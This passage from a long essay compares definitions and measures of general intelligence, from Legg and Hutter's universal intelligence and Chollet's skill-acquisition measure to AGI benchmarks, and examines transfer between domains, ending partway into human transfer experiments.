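Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
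| Third | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.250** | **0.244** |

The specialist is useless in two of the three environments, but it wins because the first environment has more weight than the other two together.

Deep Blue doesn't benefit in the same way because chess is complicated. If the shortest program for chess and an opponent were 1,000 bits long, the game's weight would be about 1 in 10^301. Being good at complicated activities such as chess, contract law and plumbing would therefore add very little to an agent's score compared with a small improvement at a very simple one, such as guessing coins. This is a strange way to count breadth if the aim is to capture what impresses people about human intelligence. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

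### Two troubles with the weights

The first problem is that no program can calculate K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, but some of those may run for ever, and no general method exists for telling which will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence with randomness. Nobody can check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern, but statisticians can check for many patterns and still keep a strict definition of randomness as their ideal. Legg and Joel Veness followed this approach in 2013 with an approximate test that runs agents on a sample of randomly generated programs.

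This defence seems fair, since a definition can be useful even if it can't be used as a test. But the second problem affects the ideal itself, and so also affects any approximation of it.

K depends on the reference machine. In the example above, another machine might need 3 bits for the first environment and as many as before for the other two. The specialist's score would fall to 0.125 and the generalist's to 0.169, so a one-bit change would reverse their order.

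The choice of machine usually matters little when K measures the complexity of a long string, because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. But in the intelligence formula K is an exponent, so ten extra bits reduce a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no limit to how misleading the choice of reference machine can be. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing, an environment can give ordinary rewards while the agent follows the rule and zero forever once the agent breaks it. On some reference machine, this environment has a very short program and therefore gets most of the weight. An agent that follows the rule, even by doing nothing, then gets very nearly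 the highest possible score on that machine.

The same trick works against AIXI. If its first action is to turn left, one can build an environment that always gives zero reward to agents that start by turning left and maximum reward to all others. On a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to zero. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

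A defender could reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One idea is to allow only machines that can imitate an ordinary machine with a short program. This doesn't work well, because a rigged machine may need only ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The idea also leaves open which machine counts as ordinary.

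The measure can rank agents once people agree on a reference machine. But their choice of machine also determines which environments matter, and the formula was supposed to settle that without human judgement. The theory is still influential. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

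### Adding a charge for resources

LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence* describes universal intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "efficiently", but the formula doesn't measure efficiency. AIXI gets the top score even though it would need unlimited computation. A large part of recent progress in AI would also leave the score unchanged, because a system trained with a third of the computation has the same universal intelligence if it behaves in the same way. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a system to match the best image-recognition program of 2012 has fallen by about two-thirds a year.

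In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. This includes efficiency but not breadth. A chess program that made perfect use of its processor would meet the definition as fully as a person who could do many jobs, and the program wouldn't need to learn anything.

Goertzel's early definition was the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. It excludes the coin-guessing specialist but doesn't mention cost. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he added a charge for resources and called the result "efficient pragmatic general intelligence":

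Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × [η(Q) / Q] × V, summed over all environments μ, goals g, time spans T and amounts of resources Q

Here ν(μ) is the probability of meeting environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the probability of having goal g there. V is how well the agent can expect to achieve that goal over time T. Q is an amount of computation, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that much in pursuing the goal. "Pragmatic" means that the probabilities can describe the world the agent lives in. Goertzel's measure therefore depends openly on the chosen environments and goals, while Legg and Hutter's depends less visibly on the choice of machine.

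Dividing each score by the computation used can reverse the ranking in the earlier example. Suppose the specialist uses two units of computation in its environment and the generalist uses one unit in each of the three environments. The generalist's score stays at 0.244, while the specialist's falls to 0.125. If the generalist used more computation per environment than the specialist, the division would widen the specialist's lead instead.

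However, dividing by computation causes the same problem here as in Yudkowsky's ratio. A third agent that earned only 0.1 in each environment but used a tenth of a unit of computation would score 0.406. It would beat both of the others despite achieving little, because it used so little computation. An agent that earns nothing in an environment also loses no score by using more computation there, because zero divided by any amount is still zero. Comparing agents on equal resources, as Yudkowsky ended up doing, would avoid both problems, although someone would have to choose the amount.

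Q, the measure of resources used, also needs a unit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year. If Q were in dollars, the measured intelligence of an unchanged program could therefore rise at least fourfold a year. Counting operations avoids this problem but leaves out memory, data and energy.

Goertzel also proposed measuring breadth separately, using entropy to measure how evenly an agent's competence is spread across environments. An agent with all its competence in one environment scores zero for breadth, and an agent with the same total competence spread over many environments scores higher. This improves on a single total because it shows that the specialist in the example can do only one thing, despite its high total score.

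### Scarcity as the reason for intelligence

The AI researcher Pei Wang sees limited resources as the reason intelligence exists. He defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite memory and processing power, must respond in real time, and must be open to tasks that nobody anticipated. A doctor in a busy emergency department works in these conditions. Patients arrive with unfamiliar combinations of symptoms, some test results are missing, and the doctor must make a diagnosis quickly, even if it is imperfect.

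On Wang's view, AIXI isn't the most intelligent agent possible, because it never runs out of time or memory and so never faces the problem that intelligence solves. A calculator doesn't qualify as intelligent either, because it follows the same procedure however often someone uses it. Wang separates intelligence from skill, so a system could be very intelligent and still know little. Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency similarly distinguishes how readily a system learns from what it can already do.

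The drawback is that Wang's definition gives no score. If one system adapts to a thermostat's environment and another to a city's, both with limited resources, the definition doesn't establish how much more intelligent the second is. Openness to new tasks implies some breadth but doesn't determine how much.

Wang has proposed four standards for judging definitions of intelligence, adapted from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good definition should be close to what people already mean by the word, exact, useful for research, and simple. No definition here is best on all four. Legg and Hutter's is far more exact than Wang's, but Wang's is closer to the situation of real people, animals and machines.

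In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) applies these standards to six kinds of definition, including those based on reward, adaptation and learning efficiency. He prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and benefit from the predictions. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's later division of intelligence into prediction and steering.

In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett follows Wang in treating intelligence as adaptation, and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. A scientist has to decide what is worth finding out, plan experiments, distinguish causes from coincidences, and judge when to stop exploring and use what is already known. Bennett thinks the main obstacles are now the amounts of data and energy that AI systems need to learn.

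This definition concerns problems whose answers nobody knows yet, which an exam can't cover. Genewein and colleagues mention several research results that AI systems have already produced, such as a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in finite time. But they expect such work to become cheap only in the future, and today it can require very large amounts of computing. A test that counted only discoveries would ignore how much computing they took, but judging systems on efficiency alone might undervalue a proof that no human had managed.

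### Work as the standard

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition requires breadth, since excelling at one occupation isn't enough, and it doesn't depend on reference machines or psychological theories. It has no learning requirement, so a separately trained system for each job would satisfy it.

The charter doesn't mention cost either. A machine that drafted better contracts than a lawyer but used $10,000 of electricity for each one would outperform the lawyer without replacing them. By contrast, the 2047 forecast of "high-level machine intelligence" came from a survey question about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

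Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that phrases such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" don't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. The charter has the same gaps. "Most" work could mean most occupations, hours or wages, and these measures would give different answers if machines took over a few very large occupations first.

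Profit alone is a worse standard for general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. The paper objects that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent.

### People as the standard

Morris and colleagues proposed a grid in 2023, usually known as Levels of AGI, in which a system counts as "competent" AGI if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists further principles behind the grid. The tasks should be ones people value in real life. A system doesn't need a body, although one would make it more general. It doesn't need to be in use either, since a law or a safety concern might keep a capable system off the market.

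In 2023 "Levels of AGI" rated the best language models as "emerging" AGI, the lowest of its levels for general AI. Its grid of performance and generality is hard to use for precise ratings because it has no fixed set of tasks. It also ignores resources, so a system that needs a power station gets the same rating as an equally capable one that runs on a laptop.

Burnell and colleagues partly filled the first gap in 2026 with a follow-up that divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

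Testers would give people and machines the same tasks under the same conditions, and keep the test questions private so that developers couldn't train systems on them. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people that the system outperforms. They wouldn't average these percentages into a single score, so a system could be reported as outperforming 99% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning.

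The comparison group has also changed, from people who have the skill to a sample meant to represent all adults who have finished secondary school. This matters for specialised skills, because someone who has had a month of violin lessons plays better than most adults but worse than most violinists.

Burnell and colleagues give learning a larger part than the 2023 grid did. They list six kinds, including learning from rewards, from watching others and from practice, and they think a robust system should also retain what it learns. Speed depends partly on hardware, so they treat it as a separate measurement. They still want testers to record it, because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

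They also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. This is sensible for predicting what the system will do in use, but it can confuse a test of ability. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. People in the comparison group would at least need the same tools. The framework is still mostly a plan. The 2026 paper profiles only imaginary systems and notes that good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce.

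*A Definition of AGI* scores real systems on ten abilities, each weighted at 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The abilities are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The definition leaves out some of the theory's abilities, such as smell and touch, because it concerns the mind and not the body's senses and muscles. It also splits long-term memory into two abilities.

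| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Updating a list of digits | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0% | 0% |
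| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reaction time, quick sums | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The website of *A Definition of AGI* still lists scores for only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses scores from the same source. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its 57% is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

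The score of zero for memory storage is the most informative figure. These models didn't permanently learn from their conversations, so users had to explain the same things again. Developers partly worked around this by letting a model take in a very large amount of text at once, such as all the code for a program. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they are expensive, fail on tasks that take weeks, and make a system look more general than it is.

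The total hides this kind of weakness, since a system could score 90% without being able to retain anything new. The paper warns about this and recommends publishing all ten scores. It also compares a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, which fits badly with adding up the scores. Multiplying them would match the comparison better, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both get zero, and the result wouldn't show the progress between them.

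A larger doubt is whether the ten abilities are the right ones for machines. Psychologists found them by comparing people with one another, and an AI system might do the same jobs with a different set of abilities. Burnell and colleagues admit that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that machines may have abilities that people lack. Both frameworks can show how closely a machine matches a human profile, but neither has yet shown how much a gap in that profile affects the work a machine can do.

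### How the definitions compare

In this table, "learning" means that the definition gives credit for acquiring new knowledge or skills, and not only for having them.

| Definition | Breadth | Resources | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Yes, but with no list of domains | Yes | Only through its results |
| Legg and Hutter | Yes, all computable environments, mostly simple ones | No | Indirectly, since the agent must discover how each environment works |
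| Kurzweil | No | Yes, including time | No |
| Goertzel (2010) | Yes, for chosen environments and goals | Yes, computation | Indirectly |
| Wang | Openness to new tasks, with no measure | Yes, scarcity is essential | Yes, it is central |
| Bennett | Yes, the range of a scientist | Yes, especially data and energy | Yes, it is central |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, most valuable work | No | No |
| Levels of AGI | Yes, most cognitive tasks | No | Yes, as one requirement |
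| Burnell and colleagues | Yes, ten faculties | Speed only, reported separately | Yes, one faculty of ten |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Yes, ten abilities | Speed only, 10% of the total | Yes, mainly as memory storage, 10% of the total |

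## Why is transfer between domains treated as the sign of generality?

None of the definitions in the table above mentions transfer, yet many researchers regard it as the best sign that a system is general. They reason roughly as follows:

1. A system has trained in 100 domains, from chess to tax law, and scores well in all of them.
2. It may have 100 separate skills, like the apps on a phone, or one ability that it uses in every domain.
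3. Both explanations predict high scores in those 100 domains, so more tests there can't show which is right.
4. The explanations differ about a 101st domain that nothing prepared the system for. Separate skills give no reason to expect success there, but a shared ability does.
5. Performance in unfamiliar domains is therefore better evidence of generality than any number of scores in familiar ones.

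Suppose a tester initially thinks the two explanations are equally likely. A system with separate skills would have a 5% chance of passing a test in the new domain by luck, and a system with a shared ability would have a 60% chance. If the system passes, the probability that it has a shared ability rises from 50% to 92%. If it fails, the probability falls only to 30%, because a system with a shared ability would often fail too.

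A system might also fall in between, with ten abilities that each cover ten of the domains. It would then do well in the 101st only if that domain resembled one of the ten groups.

AI researchers once inferred general ability from a single skill. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes Allen Newell and his colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. They also wondered whether there might be a trick to chess that was as unlike human thought as a wheel is unlike a leg. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good expected a chess program of grandmaster strength to bring us very close to an ultra-intelligent machine. Inferring general ability from chess is reasonable for people, who learn the game using memory and planning skills that they also use elsewhere. The inference failed for Deep Blue, whose programmers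 built it only to play chess.

### How "cross-domain" became a claim about transfer

When Yudkowsky proposed his definition in 2008, he wrote that an intelligence should still do impressive things when it meets something it hasn't seen before or when somebody changes the rules a little. Breadth alone isn't enough to meet this standard. A phone can have apps for many different tasks, but a small change in the rules of chess would still defeat its chess program.

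Success in an unfamiliar domain can come from built-in knowledge, from learning in other domains, or from learning on the spot, and only the second of these is transfer. A tennis player who picks up badminton in an afternoon uses reflexes they were born with, footwork from tennis, and what they learn in the first few rallies.

One reader objected that people are not so different from the tiger that eats poisoned meat, because investors had just lost fortunes on mortgage-backed securities they didn't understand. Yudkowsky replied that people can use their own abilities to fight back against a bad investment, if they think of doing so, whereas the tiger can't understand what is being done to it. This seems right, but it makes generality a matter of degree. Yudkowsky agreed that human generality has limits, and noted that people are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs.

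Another commenter noticed that the formula, optimisation power divided by resources, covers "efficient" and "optimisation" but leaves "cross-domain" undefined. He suggested that crossing domains means finding a mapping from one domain to another and using it to apply a method that works in the first to the second.

For example, a plumber learning about electricity can match water pressure to voltage and the flow of water to current. The plumber already knows that a narrow pipe carries less water at the same pressure, and can infer that a wire with more resistance carries less current at the same voltage. But the mapping is incomplete, because water pours out of a cut pipe, while cutting a wire stops the current.

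This proposal makes "cross-domain" a claim about transfer, because the method has to come from another domain. The commenter wasn't sure how to measure transfer. He considered the greatest distance between domains that an agent can bridge, the number and complexity of the mappings it finds, and how quickly it finds them. He also noted that finding mappings is itself a skill, so it might be just one more domain. All of these measures require a way to tell domains apart, and a third reader doubted that anyone could define domains mathematically.

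Goertzel treats transfer as one of the features of general intelligence that AI researchers broadly agree on. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* he writes that a general system should be good at carrying knowledge from one problem or context to others, and should handle situations quite unlike those its creators anticipated.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, goes further in remarks posted as *Demis Hassabis: Transfer learning is key to AGI*, calling transfer to a "totally new domain" the key to general intelligence. He has played so many board games, for example, that he could apply rules of thumb from them to a new one straight away. He thought no machine could do this at the time, and he expected the solution to involve abstract, conceptual knowledge.

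In a later interview with CMSWire, Hassabis describes learning as "almost a defining feature" of AGI and explains "general" as the ability to learn in any domain. This requirement differs from transfer, because a machine could learn every board game from scratch without any game helping it learn the next.

### Skill that developers can buy

A tester who uses an unfamiliar domain needs to know what knowledge and training the system already had. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) tries to account for this. He argues that high skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence by itself, because developers can reach it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests based on his paper, describes this as letting developers "buy" skill.

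According to MIRI, for example, Google first made precise maps of almost every road, motorway ramp and car park in the country for its early driverless cars. A car with such a map may drive very well, but that doesn't show how well it would drive in an unmapped town.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a chosen range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is:

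score = skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Skill reached is how well the system performs in the test after learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from the practice. It is 0 if the simplest solution to the practice cases also solves the test, and close to 1 if that solution hardly helps.
- Priors are the useful information about the task that the system had at the start.
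- Experience is the useful information that it received while learning. Hearing again what it already knows doesn't count.

The system's intelligence is its average score over all the tasks in the chosen range. The full formula also gives some tasks more weight than others and averages over different courses of training.

Suppose three systems learn an unfamiliar card game and all reach a skill of 80 out of 100. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and the amounts of information are in invented units.

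| System | Priors | Experience | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns quickly from little | 10 | 30 | 80 × 0.5 ÷ 40 | 1.00 |
| Has card strategy built in | 70 | 10 | 80 × 0.5 ÷ 80 | 0.50 |
| Practises for a very long time | 10 | 150 | 80 × 0.5 ÷ 160 | 0.25 |

An ordinary test would rate the three systems as equal. If the test only repeated hands from the practice games, the generalisation difficulty would be 0, and all three systems would score 0 however well they played.

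Chollet also distinguishes levels of generalisation:

- A system with no generalisation never meets anything new. A noughts-and-crosses program with a stored reply to every position is one.
- Local generalisation is coping with new cases of a familiar task, as when a program recognises a cat in a photograph it hasn't seen.
- Broad generalisation is coping with a wide range of related tasks, including situations that the developers didn't foresee. A robot would need it to pass the "coffee test" that MIRI describes, which is to enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee there.
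- Extreme generalisation is coping with entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of it only in living things.

To test generality, a situation has to be new to the developers as well as to the system. If the developers foresee an emergency and write a rule for it, the system may handle it perfectly the first time, but the developers did the generalising.

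The formula has some of the same problems as Legg and Hutter's. It measures information by the length of the shortest program, which nobody can calculate in general, and someone has to choose the tasks. It also gives little weight to skill in itself. A character in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. This seems fair, since an experienced surgeon who has become slow to learn new techniques still has something most people would call intelligence.

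The formula also gives no direct credit for transfer. Suppose a Spanish speaker learns Italian in 300 hours and a Finnish speaker learns it equally well in 600. The Spanish speaker has benefited from transfer, but if measurement starts with the Italian lessons, their Spanish counts as a prior and goes into the denominator. The Finnish speaker might therefore score higher. Chollet's measure is meant to isolate the ability to learn, whereas a test of transfer measures how much earlier learning helps, so a system could do well on one and poorly on the other.

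Aguilera Briones similarly argues that definitions of AGI based on performance, on a profile of mental abilities and on efficient learning describe three different quantities, rather than giving three estimates of the same one.

### When are two domains separate?

Anyone who claims transfer assumes that the system has crossed from one domain to another. Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to start, counts two domains as separate if it is possible to learn to reason well about at least one without knowing how to reason about the other. By this test, arithmetic and accounting are separate, because a child can learn arithmetic without any accounting, even though accountants need arithmetic.

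Blue cars and red cars belong to the same domain. Almost any method for predicting or controlling a blue car also works for a red one, and someone who understands blue cars needs to learn little or nothing more to understand red ones. A developer could build a machine that reasons well about blue cars and badly about red ones, but only by adding something that stops it from applying its model of blue cars to red ones.

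Some knowledge is common to many domains, so Arbital also allows for a shared background. Physics and chemistry both use arithmetic, for example, but they can still count as distinct domains if we take arithmetic for granted and ask what else each one needs.

Other cases are harder to judge. Researchers may disagree on whether an AI that is good at designing cars would be close to being able to design aeroplanes. They may also disagree on whether an AI with superhuman skill at designing cars and their software would be at least as good as people at inventing mathematical proofs, or would need to know most of what is needed to understand human psychology.

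According to Arbital, people disagree about how close two domains are because they hold different beliefs about general intelligence. Someone who thinks the natural way to build a superhuman car designer is to apply a general learning method to cars will expect the designer to need little change before it can prove theorems, and will see car design and theorem proving as close. Someone more impressed by chess programs that can't play Go will expect a specialised car designer to be easier to build, and will see the domains as far apart.

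The argument from transfer is partly circular. We want to use transfer to find out whether a system has a shared ability, but how far apart two domains are depends on how the system works. Measuring distance by the extra learning a system needs in the second domain doesn't help, because domains would then be close whenever transfer between them was large, and far transfer would be nearly impossible by definition.

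A tester can avoid the circle by measuring the distance between domains with one group of learners and testing another. For example, if people who play chess learn Go no faster than people who don't, the tester could call the games far apart and then see whether a machine's chess training helps it with Go. But two domains that are far apart for people may be close for a machine.

Where the border between domains is drawn can change the result a great deal. In the earlier calculation, passing a test in the 101st domain raised the probability of a shared ability to 92%, because a system with separate skills had only a 5% chance of passing. If the new domain is so similar to one of the 100 that a system with separate skills would pass half the time, the same success raises the probability only from 50% to 55%. A tester who draws the borders after seeing the results can therefore make almost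 any success look like either transfer or practice.

### One method, three networks

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero shows that a system's training method can be general even if what it learns is not. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied AlphaZero to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

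AlphaZero was given the rules but no strategy, so its play was random at first. For each position, a neural network, which is a program with many adjustable values, rated the possible moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure used these ratings to explore the most promising moves and choose one. The program played both sides of each game this way. After each game, it adjusted the network to bring its ratings closer to the moves the search had favoured and its estimates closer to the actual result.

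AlphaZero became stronger at chess than Stockfish, then a world-champion program, within four hours of training. It passed the champion shogi program in less than two hours, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in eight. After full training, it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

AlphaZero used nearly the same method for all three games. Silver and colleagues adjusted how the program represented the board and moves, and how much randomness it used to explore. But they trained a separate network for each game, starting from random values. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) concludes that AlphaZero did not achieve strict transfer, because a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

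This exposes a gap in step 4 of the argument from transfer. AlphaZero's mastery of three board games gave good reason to expect success at a fourth, such as draughts, even though nothing it learned about one game had helped with another. It used the same way of learning for all three, and this was enough to make success in a new domain likely.

Good performance in an unfamiliar domain may show only that a system has an effective general method for learning from scratch. AlphaZero, for example, would have shown transfer only if a network already trained on chess had learned shogi faster than an untrained one.

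AlphaZero's method was also general only within limits. It relied on exact rules, which let it play many games against itself. A shopkeeper can't repeat the same Monday thousands of times to find out which prices work best. A method that learns each domain from scratch may be of little use where practice is slow or expensive.

### A collection of specialists

A single program could contain AlphaZero's three networks and a switch for choosing the game. MIRI imagines a much larger version, a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, and in this respect it would resemble a person.

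If someone tested copies of the Kludge AI with different amounts of hardware, those that did well at one task might tend to do well at others, because more hardware would improve many of its programs at once. Correlations like these, which the *g* factor summarises in people, therefore don't show that learning one task helps with another. MIRI doesn't count the Kludge AI as a general intelligence, because it wouldn't necessarily be able to solve unfamiliar problems or transfer what it had learned.

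Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has given reasons to doubt that transfer between domains matters. In 2019 he argued that advanced AI could consist of a comprehensive collection of specialised services. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services when people needed them. Together they could do most of what people want from AGI, although no single service could do another's job.

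Drexler's objection succeeds if the list of tasks is fixed, because then all that matters is whether each task gets done. The same applies to the employment test that MIRI tentatively favours as a working definition of AGI. The test is whether machines could do economically important jobs, and MIRI suggests giving them a separate vocational exam for each job. A large enough Kludge AI could pass every exam without the transfer that MIRI associates with general intelligence.

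New tasks are more difficult for the collection, because it depends on some of its services to build new ones. Suppose someone wants help with a newly invented tax. If the services that do the building have to start from nothing, the collection is like AlphaZero learning a new game. If they finish sooner because they have already built an accounting service, the collection as a whole has transferred what it learned, even though the accounting service can still do only accounting.

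We therefore have to judge transfer for the whole system. We wouldn't call a person narrow because the part of the brain that handles vision can't move the legs. Drexler's proposal shows that a general system doesn't need a single all-purpose component, but not that the whole system can handle something new without transfer.

### A system trained on nearly everything

The argument from transfer also depends on testers being able to find a domain that is new to the system. This was easy with Deep Blue, which only played chess. It is much harder with large language models, because their training text covers so much.

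Goertzel described the language models of 2023 as "closed-scope" systems. He thought their scope was limited to tasks with examples on the internet, and that they couldn't generalise to anything very different. In his view they were still narrow, but few people noticed because their scope was wider than any one person's knowledge. People, by contrast, keep working out how to do new things, and many of the tasks they describe online are ones that nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago.

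AI systems have since done things that nobody had done before, such as the Navier–Stokes proof mentioned earlier, so they can go beyond what people knew when they wrote the training text. But a system that has trained on a great deal of mathematics and then proves a new theorem has generalised within mathematics, and it may or may not have used knowledge from other domains to do so.

Testers can try to invent an unfamiliar domain, but people usually invent things out of familiar parts. A new card game will probably have suits, turns and tricks, and the model has read about hundreds of games that have them. Developers could instead leave a domain out of the training text. To do this for chess, they would have to remove the rules and records of games, along with newspaper columns, novels and programming exercises that mention chess, and then train a model on what remained.

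The shortage of unfamiliar domains makes transfer harder to detect, but doesn't show that it is absent.

### Is transfer the definition or only evidence?

Transfer is evidence of generality but does not define it. In principle, a system could become competent in a wide range of unfamiliar domains without transfer, by learning each one from scratch, as AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go. A system can also transfer what it learns between a few domains without being competent in many.

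The case for requiring transfer is much stronger if a general system also has to be efficient. Suppose each of 100 domains takes 1,000 hours to learn from scratch, and 600 of those hours go on skills that all the domains share, such as planning ahead or checking for mistakes. A learner that starts from scratch every time needs 100,000 hours to learn them all. One that learns the shared skills once and reuses them needs 600 hours plus 400 for each domain, or 40,600. After 10,000 hours, the first learner has learned 10 domains and the second has learned 23.

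The advantage depends on how much the domains have in common. If the shared part took only 10 hours, the second learner would need 99,010 hours, and transfer would hardly matter. Anyone who treats transfer as essential to general intelligence therefore assumes that resources are scarce and that different domains have a good deal in common.

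## Do humans and animals carry learning from one domain to another?

In experiments, people transfer some learning between similar tasks and very little between dissimilar ones. If transfer is the sign of generality, we would expect much more of it from people, who are the usual example of general intelligence. The *g* factor, the best-known evidence for general intelligence in humans, isn't evidence of transfer.

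### Why people who do well on one test do well on others

To extract *g*, psychologists give many people a variety of mental tests, such as defining words, completing patterns and repeating lists of digits. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. Next, they use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that would reproduce these correlations. The quantity related to all the tests is *g*, and a test's "loading" is the strength of its relation to *g*.

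*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post that defends *g*, reports on the 29 tests in the 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson battery. Every correlation between tests was positive, from 0.046 to 0.728. The tests' loadings on *g* ran from 0.279 for a visual test to 0.783 for applied mathematics problems. The product of these two loadings, about 0.22, is the part of the two tests' correlation that *g* accounts for. Across the battery, *g* accounted for 59% of the variation the tests shared, and nine narrower factors accounted for the rest.

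The post is a reply to the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argued that any set of tests with only positive correlations will produce a general factor, whether or not the scores have a single cause. The post accepts the mathematics but disputes his further claim that the correlations are positive only because psychologists design tests that way. The designers of the Woodcock-Johnson battery, for example, wanted to measure separate abilities and thought *g* was a statistical artefact. When a group of people took 42 tests from three unrelated batteries, all 861 correlations between them were positive.

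The post seems right that the correlations are real, but Shalizi's first point still stands. Positive correlations could come from one capacity that every test uses, or from many small abilities, if each test uses a different set of them and any two sets overlap.

Neither explanation implies transfer. Suppose Ann scores 40 on both a vocabulary test and a puzzle test, Ben scores 60 on both, and Cara scores 80 on both, so the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. If Ann then takes a vocabulary course and raises her vocabulary score to 70, her puzzle score may stay at 40. The correlation describes differences between people at one moment, so only a training experiment can show transfer.

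### Rectangles, triangles and verbs

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth reported some of the first experiments on the transfer of learning. They chose exercises similar to the school drills that were then thought to improve attention and accuracy in general.

In one experiment, six people estimated the areas of paper shapes. They then practised on rectangles, checking the true area after each guess, and took the first test again. The median person's error fell by about half on rectangles, but by only about a fifth on triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size. Two of the six got worse at the other shapes.

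One person improved more on the other shapes than on rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth explained that this person had noticed a habit of guessing too low and learned to correct for it, and the correction works for any shape. They concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share "identical elements", such as this correction.

In another experiment, a man known as W. spent about 250 minutes marking the verbs on printed pages. His time for a set of pages fell from 617 seconds to 431, and his errors from 22 to 11. When he marked other parts of speech, he was only about 4% faster than before the training, and his errors rose from 15 to 50.

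These experiments were rough, as Thorndike and Woodworth admitted. They had few participants and mostly no control group. Eight people who took three of the word-marking tests twice without training were 5% to 14% faster the second time, so some of the trained group's small gains may have come from repeating the test. That would further weaken the case for broad transfer.

### The general and the tumour

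A person might fail to use earlier learning because it doesn't fit the new problem, or because it never comes to mind. In 1980 the psychologists Gick and Holyoak separated these possibilities with a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

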